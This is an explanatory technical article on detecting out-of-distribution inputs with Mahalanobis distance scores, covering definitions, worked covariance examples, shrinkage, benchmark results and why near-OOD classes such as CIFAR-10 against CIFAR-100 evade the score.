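# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with Mahalanobis scores: near-OOD failures, corrections and benchmark comparisons

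## The detection task and the terms it uses

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs unlike those it was trained on. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and then gives it a photograph of a horse from a related dataset, CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists horse among the ten CIFAR-10 classes; the CIFAR-100 list has cattle, camel and elephant, but no horse. The classifier cannot output "none of these". Its last layer divides a total probability of one among the 100 classes, and the class with the largest share becomes the answer, so it labels the horse as cattle or another wrong class. An OOD detector adds a second output, a score that should be higher for inputs less like the training data.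 If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system can discard the classifier's answer or send the image to a person.

Mahalanobis detectors compute this number by measuring how far the network's internal description of the image lies from those of the training classes, relative to how much the training images' descriptions vary. Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) report that it works very well on inputs that look nothing like the training data but often fails on unseen classes that, like the horse, resemble the known ones.

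### New classes and new styles

An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same classes and the same source as the training data. Models are ordinarily trained and tested on the assumption that every input will be ID, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input does not come from the training distribution. Image benchmarks use a simpler working rule, under which an image is OOD if its true label is not one of the training classes.

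In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the paper behind a widely used benchmark suite, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) wrote that earlier work had never formally defined OOD, and they proposed a definition. Roughly, one distribution is OOD relative to another if some region holds nearly all of the first distribution's probability and practically none of the second's. Pictures of cars are OOD for a dataset of labelled animals because the dataset never pairs a car with the label "car". The definition covers pairs of image and label, but a detector receives only the image. Much of the difficulty comes from this mismatch, because a horse and a cow have different labels but can look much alike at 32 by 32 pixels.

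An input can differ from the training data by showing a new class of object, which researchers call semantic shift, or by showing a familiar class in an unfamiliar style, which they call covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. For example, a road-scene system that was never trained on bicycles encounters semantic shift when one appears, and covariate shift at nightfall, when the categories are familiar but the images are dark. In the notation of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X).

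A blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog, so Zhang and colleagues count blurred and restyled pictures of known classes as ID, and a good classifier should still label them correctly. This choice depends on what the classifier is for, and Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions. The operator of a medical image classifier may prefer the system to refuse any input that deviates from its training data, including images taken with new scanner settings. Yang and colleagues' broadest definition therefore makes OOD inputs those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

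Detectors can confuse a change of style with a change of class. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors relied heavily on style. They did well when the OOD images also differed in style, but did worse when the test included restyled images of known classes, which they tended to flag as OOD. A simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detected changes of style almost perfectly. A high score on a test where class and style change together is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise a new class.

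Near-OOD inputs belong to unseen classes that resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs differ from the training classes in both content and style. Dataset pairs are usually written with the in-distribution (ID) dataset first. CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is a standard far-OOD case, in which a classifier trained on animals and vehicles is given photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 is the standard near-OOD case. Krizhevsky and two colleagues drew both CIFAR datasets from the same pool of 80 million tiny images, so a detector has little difference in style to use, and some of the classes are similar. For example, the "truck" class in CIFAR-10 contains only big trucks, while CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks.

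*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark suite, defines near-OOD datasets as those that change only the classes, and far-OOD datasets as those that also add an obvious change of style. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç and colleagues, 2026) still uses these terms but defines them more loosely, describing near-OOD images as "semantically or visually closer" to the ID classes. Nearness is a matter of degree, and different measures of it can disagree. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) measures it by how readily an ensemble of classifiers confuses the OOD images with known classes. By that measure, the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST are far from the handwritten digits of MNIST, but *OpenOOD* classifies the same pair as near-OOD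 because the backgrounds are similar.

### Features, covariance and Mahalanobis distance

A neural network classifies an image in stages called layers, each of which converts one list of numbers into another. The list produced by the last layer before the classification layer is the image's feature vector, and its entries are the features. A ResNet-18, a common small image network, produces 512 of them. Images that the network handles similarly tend to have similar feature vectors, so each training class forms a cloud of points in a 512-dimensional space. The centre of this cloud is the class mean, which is the average of each feature over the class's training images.

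A distance from the centre is hard to interpret without knowing the shape of the cloud of points. Variance measures the spread of a single feature, and covariance measures how two features vary together. To calculate covariance, each image's deviation from the mean on one feature is multiplied by its deviation on the other, and the products are averaged. A positive covariance means that the two features tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix is a square table of the covariances between all pairs of features, with the variances on its diagonal.

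For example, suppose a class has four training images, each with two features, and their feature vectors are (13, 13), (7, 7), (11, 9) and (9, 11). The class mean is (10, 10). The deviations on the first feature are 3, −3, 1 and −1, so its variance is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5. The second feature has the same variance. The products of the deviations are 9, 9, −1 and −1, so the covariance is 16/4 = 4. The points therefore form a narrow ellipse along the rising diagonal.

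An eigen-direction of the covariance matrix is an axis of such an ellipse, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the features along that axis. Here the long axis has a variance of 9 and is the rising diagonal, along which both features increase together. The short axis has a variance of 1 and is the falling diagonal, along which one feature increases as the other decreases. The coordinates along these two axes are uncorrelated.

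Now two new images arrive, A at (12, 12) and B at (12, 8). Both lie 2 units from the mean on each feature, so both have a Euclidean (ordinary straight-line) distance of √8, about 2.83. The squared Mahalanobis distance takes the deviation along each eigen-direction, squares it, divides it by the variance in that direction, and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) = \sum_{d} \frac{l_d^{2}}{\lambda_d}$$

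Here z is the feature vector, μ the class mean, Σ the covariance matrix, l_d the deviation along eigen-direction d, and λ_d the eigenvalue for that direction.

| Point | Euclidean distance | Squared deviation, long axis (variance 9) | Squared deviation, short axis (variance 1) | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (12, 12) | 2.83 | 8 | 0 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| B (12, 8) | 2.83 | 0 | 8 | 8/1 = 8 |

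All four training images have a squared Mahalanobis distance of exactly 2, so A is more typical of the class than any of them. B's squared distance is four times theirs, so B is twice as far from the class mean. Checking the features one at a time would have missed B, because each of its features is less than one standard deviation (√5, about 2.24) from the mean. B is unusual because it combines a high first feature with a low second one, in a class where the two normally rise together.

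The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the measure in 1936. In a classifier with many classes, the standard Mahalanobis score (MD) is the squared distance to the nearest class mean. It uses a shared covariance, a single matrix estimated from the spread of the training features around their own class means. The calculation is the same as in the example, except that the sum has 512 terms for a ResNet-18, one for each eigen-direction. A small deviation counts heavily in a direction where the training data hardly vary.

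### The softmax baseline and the two measures of success

The simplest alternative to a distance score is the classifier's own confidence. The classification layer outputs an unbounded number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that sum to one. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these probabilities. It serves as a baseline detector, with a low MSP taken as a sign of an OOD input.

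Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established this baseline but warned against reading the probability literally. Exponentiating the logits magnifies small differences between them. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 67%, and doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises it to 87%. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. MSP was still usually lower on OOD inputs than on correctly classified ID ones, which is enough for detection because a detector only has to rank inputs.

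AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

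Ten invented scores, five from ID images and five from OOD images, show how the two measures work:

| OOD score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | ID | ID | OOD | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

Each of the five OOD images can be paired with each of the five ID images, giving 25 pairs. The OOD image with score 3 scores higher than two ID images, those with scores 6 and 7 score higher than four each, and those with scores 9 and 10 score higher than all five. The ranking is therefore correct in 20 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 80%. FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts at least 95% of the ID images. Accepting four of the five would give only 80%, so the threshold must be just above 8, the highest ID score. Three of the five OOD images, with scores 3, 6 and 7, fall below this threshold and are also accepted, so FPR95 is 60%.

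Most of the error in both metrics comes from the ID image with score 8. If its score fell to 5.5, AUROC would rise to 22/25, or 88%, and FPR95 would drop from 60% to 20%. Because FPR95 depends on the most unusual ID images while AUROC averages over all of them, a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still have an FPR95 that few operators would accept.

Real results on near-OOD images are similar to the invented ones. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 80.27% and an FPR95 of 54.80% for MSP with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. Papers disagree about which group counts as positive, so the FPR95 figure may instead be the share of ID images rejected at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. Swapping the ID and OOD datasets changes the difficulty. With the same type of network, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 80.14% for MSP on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 and 89.27% on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

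Nearness also makes detection harder in text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program on newspaper articles to label each word's part of speech, then tried to detect words from other sources using MSP. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. The program's average top probability on the weblog words was 93%.

### Why the detector should leave the network alone

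MSP and the Mahalanobis score are both post-hoc detectors, which means they compute a score from an already trained network without retraining it. This is useful in practice because, as Yang and colleagues note, the cost of retraining a model in production can be prohibitive. Alternatives may also require training and deploying a second model, or learning from a sample of OOD data, and Ren and colleagues point out that no such sample exists in some applications.

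A post-hoc score also does not change the classifier's predictions. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, all post-hoc detectors used the same network, which classified 77.25% of ID test images correctly. The methods that changed the training had reported accuracies between 61.60% and 77.20%.

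## Fitting the standard Mahalanobis score

Fitting a Mahalanobis detector takes one pass over the training images. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the following procedure for a classifier with C classes and N training images.

1. Feed every training image through the network and record its feature vector z_i.
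2. Average the feature vectors of each class to obtain the class means μ_c.
3. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all N deviations together:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^{T}$$

4. Invert Σ. For a new image with features z, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and keep the smallest:

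$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=\min_{c}\,(z-\mu_c)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

5. Score a set of ID images that played no part in training, and place the threshold where 95% of their scores fall below it.

Lee and colleagues negate the distance so that the confidence score is high for ID images. The sign does not change how images rank from most to least ID.

The threshold has to come from held-out images because distances on the training images are too small. With the covariance formula above, the average squared distance of the training images from their own class means always equals the number of features, which is 2 in the two-feature example and 512 for a ResNet-18. New images of the same classes usually lie further out because the network's weights, the class means and the covariance were not fitted to them. A threshold taken from the training images would therefore reject more than the intended 5%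 of ID inputs. The held-out set need not be large. With 1,000 images, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, and the acceptance rate on further ID images will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. None of the five steps requires OOD images.

An engineer can also add a class later without retraining. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and covariance, then replace the shared covariance matrix with a weighted average that gives the old matrix weight C/(C+1) and the new class's covariance weight 1/(C+1). They tested this on a ResNet that had learned half of the CIFAR-100 classes, adding the other half one at a time and assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean. They scored each classifier by the area under a curve that plots accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones. The Mahalanobis classifier scored 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for a softmax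 layer that they retrained as classes arrived and 32.9% for Euclidean distance.

### From Gaussian classes to softmax

The motivation for the score is a link between softmax classifiers and an older statistical model, linear discriminant analysis. This model assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and that the classes differ in their means but share a covariance. Class c then has the density

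$$p(z\mid c)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^{d}\,|\Sigma|}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (z-\mu_c)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\right)$$

where d is the number of features. If π_c is the share of images that belong to class c, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class as π_c p(z|c) divided by the sum of the same product over all classes. Multiplying out the squared distance splits it into three terms:

$$(z-\mu_c)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)=z^{T}\Sigma^{-1}z-2\mu_c^{T}\Sigma^{-1}z+\mu_c^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

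The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z does not depend on the class. It appears in the numerator and in every part of the denominator, so it cancels, as does the factor in front of the exponential. What remains is

$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{\exp(w_c^{T}z+b_c)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_k^{T}z+b_k)},\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\quad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c$$

If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share a covariance, the class probabilities given the features are those of a softmax classifier with weights w_c and biases b_c. Lee and colleagues inferred from this that the features of a trained softmax network "might also follow" such distributions. If they do, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean measures how improbable an input is, which the softmax probabilities cannot do.

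For example, suppose there is one feature, z, and two equally common Gaussian classes with means 0 and 2 and variance 1. The log-odds in favour of the second class are then 2z − 2. At z = 10 they are 18, so the classifier gives the second class a probability above 99.99999%. Yet the input is eight standard deviations from that class's mean, a squared Mahalanobis distance of 64. The probability can be this high far from both classes because it only measures how likely each class is relative to the other.

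However, features need not be Gaussian for a softmax classifier to fit them exactly. Suppose a single feature takes only positive values, with density e^(−z) in one class and 2e^(−2z) in the other. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds is z − ln 2, so a softmax classifier can give exactly the right probabilities. Yet neither class is Gaussian, and they do not share a covariance, since their variances are 1 and 1/4. *Inference with Discriminative Posterior* (2008) cites the general theorem that, with equally common classes, the log-odds are linear in the features exactly when every class density is the product of one common factor h(z) and the exponential of a linear function of z. Gaussians with a shared covariance Σ are the special case in which h(z) is exp(−½zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

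The common factor cancels from the class probabilities. Softmax training adjusts only those probabilities, so even a perfectly trained classifier may have features with almost any common factor. The Mahalanobis score includes this factor as the quadratic term, and so depends on a part of the distribution that training leaves largely unconstrained.

Lee and colleagues supported their assumption by classifying test images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance, which matched the accuracy of the original softmax layer. But the quadratic term in this distance is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which mean is nearest. The experiment therefore shows that the class means and the shared matrix give good linear boundaries between classes, but it doesn't test whether the features of each class are Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why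 is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the shared covariance implausible for softmax networks, whose features tend to spread outwards from the origin in a different direction for each class. The score can still be useful when the assumption fails, but the case for using it then rests on its performance rather than the derivation.

### Input perturbation and the sum over layers

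Lee and colleagues made two additions to the basic score. The first alters the image before scoring it. They compute the gradient of the distance with respect to each pixel, which gives the direction in which a change to that pixel would increase the distance, and move every pixel by a small amount ε the opposite way:

$$\hat{x}=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathrm{MD}(f(x))\big)$$

Here f(x) is the feature vector of image x. The altered image is usually closer to its nearest class than the original was. The change improves detection only if it moves ID images closer by more than it moves OOD images, since lowering every score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged. Lee and colleagues justified the step by its results.

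The second addition combines scores from several depths of the network. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, and Lee and colleagues found that on some OOD datasets, scores from these layers separated OOD images from in-distribution ones better than scores from the final features. They fitted separate class means and a covariance matrix shared by all classes at the end of each block of layers, then took a weighted sum of the resulting scores. An early layer outputs a grid of values for each channel. With 64 channels and a 32 by 32 grid, that makes 65,536 features, and their covariance matrix would take up about 17 gigabytes. Averaging each channel over its grid leaves 64 features.

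The experiment that isolates the two additions used a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data. It also included ODIN, an earlier detector that perturbs the image in a similar way, divides the logits by a constant and uses the highest softmax probability as its score.

| Score | SVHN images detected when 95% of ID images pass | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.47% | 89.88% |
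| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
| MD alone | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| MD with perturbation | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| MD with sum over layers | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| MD with both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

The first column is 100% minus FPR95, so the two additions together cut FPR95 from 45.49% to 3.58%. The basic score beat MSP but fell well short of ODIN. With either addition alone, it beat ODIN too.

Both additions have settings that need tuning. Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of ε, from 0 to 0.2, and set the layer weights by logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum that best separates two groups of examples. For the results in the table, the groups were 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from SVHN. The detector was therefore tuned on the same kind of OOD images it was tested on, which inflates the result.

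Because a user may have no OOD images, Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with adversarial versions of ID images instead. They made these with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. The ResNet's detection rate then fell from 96.4% to 75.8% on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, and from 91.9% to 41.9% on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN. With a DenseNet, another type of image classifier, the rate on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN fell only from 90.8% to 89.6%.

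The paper claims that the Mahalanobis detector tuned on adversarial images outperforms even an ODIN tuned on OOD images. In its results, the Mahalanobis detector has the higher detection rate in 15 of 18 combinations of network and dataset pair. SVHN is the OOD dataset in all three exceptions. In one of them, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN's detection rate is 86.6% and the Mahalanobis detector's is 75.8%.

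Later researchers mostly dropped both additions. Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that the field has moved to using only the features just before the classification layer, and they describe the resulting score as hyperparameter-free. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also define the score without perturbation or layer weights. Researchers probably prefer this version because it has no ε or layer weights to tune on OOD data. It is also probably preferred because it needs only one forward pass through the network, whereas the perturbation needs a gradient calculation and a second forward pass for every layer scored. A row labelled "Mahalanobis" in a recent table therefore usually refers to the plain version, which detected 54.51%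 of SVHN images in 2018, rather than the version with both additions, which detected 96.42%.

### Why the classes share one covariance

A separate covariance matrix for each class would describe the features more faithfully, but most datasets are too small to estimate one. CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class, while a ResNet-18 has 512 features. After the class mean is subtracted, 500 images can vary in at most 499 directions, so the covariance matrix of a single class would have at least 13 zero eigenvalues and no inverse. Pooling the deviations from all 100 class means gives 50,000 samples for estimating one shared matrix.

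The shared matrix is an average of the class covariances, weighted by the number of images in each class, as Müller and Hein note. Using one matrix for every class keeps the distances comparable across classes. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that if the covariances differ, the Mahalanobis distance no longer ranks inputs by their probability density. The score must then be the full log-likelihood, which also accounts for how widely each class spreads.

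### How many samples a feature dimension needs

For the shared matrix to be invertible, the number of training images minus the number of classes must be at least the number of features. An accurate inverse takes many more. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and an engineer estimates the covariance of d Gaussian features from n samples. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result in random matrix theory, says that for large n and d the estimated eigenvalues range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². With 512 features, the ranges are as follows:

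| Samples | Samples per feature | Smallest estimated eigenvalue | Largest estimated eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.91 |
| 5,120 | 10 | 0.47 | 1.73 |
| 50,000 | 98 | 0.81 | 1.21 |

The score divides by these eigenvalues, so errors in the small ones distort it most. At two samples per feature, a deviation along the worst direction gets almost 12 times the weight it should. At ten per feature, it gets about twice the correct weight, and at the size of the CIFAR training sets the excess is around 20%. Real features have very unequal variances, so these figures are only a guide.

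Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the effect on text. Their task was to recognise chatbot requests that match none of the known intents, where an intent is something the user wants done, such as setting an alarm. They trained RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, on five examples of each intent from the ROSTD dataset, and then varied only the number of examples used to estimate the covariance. With 60 examples, the AUROC was 84.98% and FPR95 was 75.42%. With about 30,000, the AUROC rose to 98.92% and FPR95 fell to 4.92%. The network was the same in both cases, so the weaker result came from the poor covariance estimate rather than from the features. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples.

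Sixty examples can vary along at most 59 of 768 directions. Talur and colleagues used a pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and gives every other direction a weight of zero. At least 709 directions therefore contributed nothing to the score, however far an input deviated along them.

### Shrinkage

The usual remedy for a singular or nearly singular matrix is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a much simpler matrix:

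$$\Sigma_{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here I is the identity matrix, tr(Σ) is the sum of the eigenvalues, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The eigen-directions stay the same, and every eigenvalue moves a fraction α of the way towards the average eigenvalue. In the two-feature example, the eigenvalues were 9 and 1, and their average was 5. Setting α to 0.1 changes them to 8.6 and 1.4. The squared distance of point B, which deviates along the short axis, falls from 8 to 5.71, while that of A rises slightly from 0.89 to 0.93. With the same average, an eigenvalue of zero would become 0.5, so the inverse exists. At α = 1 all directions count equally and the score ranks inputs by Euclidean distance, so too much shrinkage removes the weighting by direction that distinguishes the method.

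The value of α can be fixed in advance or calculated. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula that estimates, from the training features alone, the α with the smallest expected squared error between the shrunken matrix and the true covariance. Talur and colleagues compared the unshrunken matrix with a fixed α of 0.1, averaging over 20 random draws of the training examples:

| Dataset | Examples used for the covariance | AUROC, no shrinkage | AUROC, α = 0.1 | AUROC, MSP |
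|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 71.39% | 94.94% | 92.96% |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.63% | 90.23% | 89.27% |
| ROSTD, all intents | 60 | 85.13% | 94.39% | 92.13% |
| CLINC150, 5 per intent | 750 | 94.34% | 94.84% | 94.08% |
| CLINC150, 10 per intent | 1,500 | 96.07% | 96.05% | 95.25% |

The Mahalanobis score performed much worse than MSP without shrinkage but better with it. Shrinkage stopped helping once there were about two examples per feature. The Ledoit–Wolf formula gave almost the same results as the fixed value. A cruder correction, which set all covariances between features to zero, also came within about half a point of shrinkage in the five-example tests. With so few examples, giving every direction some variance seems to matter more than estimating the correlations.

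Large image datasets have enough samples for the plain covariance estimate, but current work still uses shrinkage when the features make that estimate poorly conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalues are far larger than its smallest. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) scores the individual boxes that an object detector draws around objects in an image. It estimates one covariance matrix for all classes and shrinks it with the Ledoit–Wolf formula for this reason.

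Another option is to reduce the number of features before estimating the covariance. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features* projected them onto the principal components that hold 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions. This makes the inverse of the covariance stable, but it discards the low-variance directions, where the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive.

### Memory and run time

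For 512 features, the shared covariance matrix has 262,144 entries and takes about one megabyte at four bytes per entry. The means of 100 classes add 51,200 numbers. The means and covariance can be computed from running totals, so the training features need not stay in memory and the size of the fitted detector does not grow with the training set.

Memory and computation become a problem when there are many features, because the number of entries in the covariance matrix grows with the square of the dimension and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) reports that estimating the covariance of 10,000 features took at most a few minutes on a desktop processor, and that the time rose abruptly with more features. A covariance matrix for 10,000 features takes up 800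 megabytes at eight bytes per entry.

Scoring a new image takes little computation if the engineer makes use of the shared covariance. With 512 features, computing all 100 distances separately takes about 26 million multiplications. The engineer can instead use one matrix multiplication to rescale the feature vector so that the training features have a variance of 1 in every direction. After the class means are rescaled the same way, once and in advance, the Mahalanobis distances are ordinary Euclidean distances, and the total falls to about 0.3 million multiplications. By comparison, a ResNet-18 needs hundreds of millions to produce the features.

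## Why inputs close to the training classes escape the score

For an image with D features, the Mahalanobis score is a sum of D terms, one for each eigenvector of the shared covariance matrix. Each term, l_d²/λ_d, is the squared offset from the nearest class mean along that eigenvector, divided by the variance of the training features in the same direction. If offsets are measured from each training image's own class mean, λ_d is the average of l_d² over the training set, so every term averages exactly 1. A direction with a variance of 100 therefore contributes as much to a typical in-distribution score as a direction with a variance of 0.01.

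Equal weighting helps when an OOD image departs from the training data along directions in which that data hardly varies. But it hurts when OOD images differ from ID images in only a few directions, because each of the other directions still adds about 1 to every image's score, with random variation between images. Across hundreds of directions, this variation can hide the difference.

### Which directions separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10

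Ren and colleagues examined the terms of the score using a Wide ResNet 28-10, an image network with 640 features, trained only on CIFAR-100. For each eigen-direction, they compared the term's average over the CIFAR-100 test images (ID) with its average over the CIFAR-10 images (OOD). The OOD average was clearly higher in the 120 directions with the largest eigenvalues, but the two averages were similar in the other 520. The sum over all directions gave an AUROC of 74.98%.

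Ren and colleagues then computed the score from only part of the sum, starting with the highest-variance directions and adding more. AUROC rose to a peak of 79.72% with 76 directions, then fell by almost five percentage points as they added the remaining 564. They found the peak by trying every possible number of directions on the test data, so an engineer who had to fix the number in advance would probably do slightly worse. When they instead removed the highest-variance directions, AUROC fell. They conjecture that the top 120 directions encode features that distinguish kinds of object, and that the rest encode features common to ID and OOD images.

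An earlier experiment of the same kind gave the opposite result on a far-OOD pair. Kamoi and Kobayashi split the 512 directions of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into the top nine, which held about 70% of the variance, and the remaining 503. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the AUROC was 88.09% with the top nine, 94.05% with the other 503 and 93.92% with all 512, so leaving out the directions that held most of the variance did not reduce it.

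Those low-variance directions contain little information about an image's class. In a separate test, Kamoi and Kobayashi ranked the directions by the overall variance of the features, without subtracting class means, and trained a simple classifier on part of them. The first nine directions gave 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. Yet the features of house numbers spread more than those of ID images even along directions where the training features barely vary. The two sets of results are compatible if house numbers disturb the features in hundreds of directions, while CIFAR-10 images, which come from the same source as CIFAR-100, mainly disturb the directions the network uses to tell objects apart.

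### A simulation with one informative direction

Ren and colleagues isolated the problem with artificial data. Each point has 1,024 independent Gaussian features with a standard deviation of 0.25. The two ID classes have means of −1 and +1 in the first feature and zero in all the others. The two OOD groups have means of −3 and +3 in the first feature and otherwise have the same distribution as the ID classes. The researchers drew 10,000 training points per ID class, then tested on 100 points from each ID class and OOD group.

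The first feature alone separates the groups almost perfectly, because an OOD mean lies 2 units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class mean. The full score does much worse because of how squared Gaussian variables behave. The square of a standard Gaussian variable has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Shifting the variable by δ before squaring raises the mean to 1 + δ² and the variance to 2 + 4δ².

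An ID score is the sum of 1,024 unshifted squares, so it has a mean of 1,024, a variance of 2,048 and a standard deviation of about 45. In an OOD score, one term is shifted by δ = 8, which raises the mean to 1,024 + 64 = 1,088, the variance to 2,048 + 256 = 2,304 and the standard deviation to 48. The means therefore differ by 64, which is only 1.3 to 1.4 times the standard deviation of either group.

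The AUROC follows from the difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score, since it is the probability that this difference is positive. The difference has a mean of 64 and a variance of 2,048 + 2,304 = 4,352. Sums of this many terms are nearly Gaussian, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^{2}}{\sqrt{4D+4\delta^{2}}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{64}{\sqrt{4\times1{,}024+4\times64}}\right)=\Phi(0.970)\approx 83.4\%$$

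where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. Ren and colleagues measured 83.13%. With 200 ID and 200 OOD test points, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so the close match is partly luck.

Changing the number of features while leaving the first one alone gives the following values under the same approximation:

| Features | ID score, mean (standard deviation) | OOD score, mean (standard deviation) | AUROC | FPR95 |
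|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 (11) | 128 (20) | 99.8% | 1% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 (45) | 1,088 (48) | 83.4% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 (141) | 10,064 (142) | 62.5% | 88% |

The gap between the means is 64 in every row, and the detector gets worse only because the spread grows. When there are many uninformative features, the offset must grow with the fourth root of their number to keep AUROC constant, so sixteen times as many features require an offset twice as large.

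The same score can do so well on far-OOD images because it adds up small differences across many directions. Suppose the OOD points have the same means as the ID classes, but their variance is 10% larger in each of the 1,024 directions. Each direction alone gives an AUROC of about 51.5%, but summing over all of them produces a gap of 102 between the mean scores and an AUROC of about 94%. The same sum is poor at detecting a large change in only one direction.

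Ren and colleagues also trained one-layer neural networks on the simulated data, and the scores computed from the networks' features overlapped in the same way. RMD, a variant of the score that subtracts a background distance, separated the two groups perfectly on the original data. The simulation supports the claim that uninformative directions dilute the signal, whichever directions those are. It does not explain why the informative directions in CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 had the highest variance, because all the simulated features have the same variance around their class means.

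### Errors in the estimated covariance

The calculation so far assumes that the detector uses the true covariance. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, attribute the near-OOD failure to errors in the estimated covariance. They drew n training points from a Gaussian distribution with uncorrelated features of variance 1, fitted the mean and covariance, and measured the distances of n new points from the same distribution. With 5,000 training points, the new points' distances increasingly exceeded those of the training points as the number of features grew.

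They concluded that with 2,000 features, close to the 2,048 of a ResNet-101, a detector fitted to 5,000 points could recognise OOD points only if their unsquared Mahalanobis distance was above 62. With 20,000 points, the limit fell to 50. Under the true covariance, a typical ID point would be at about 45.

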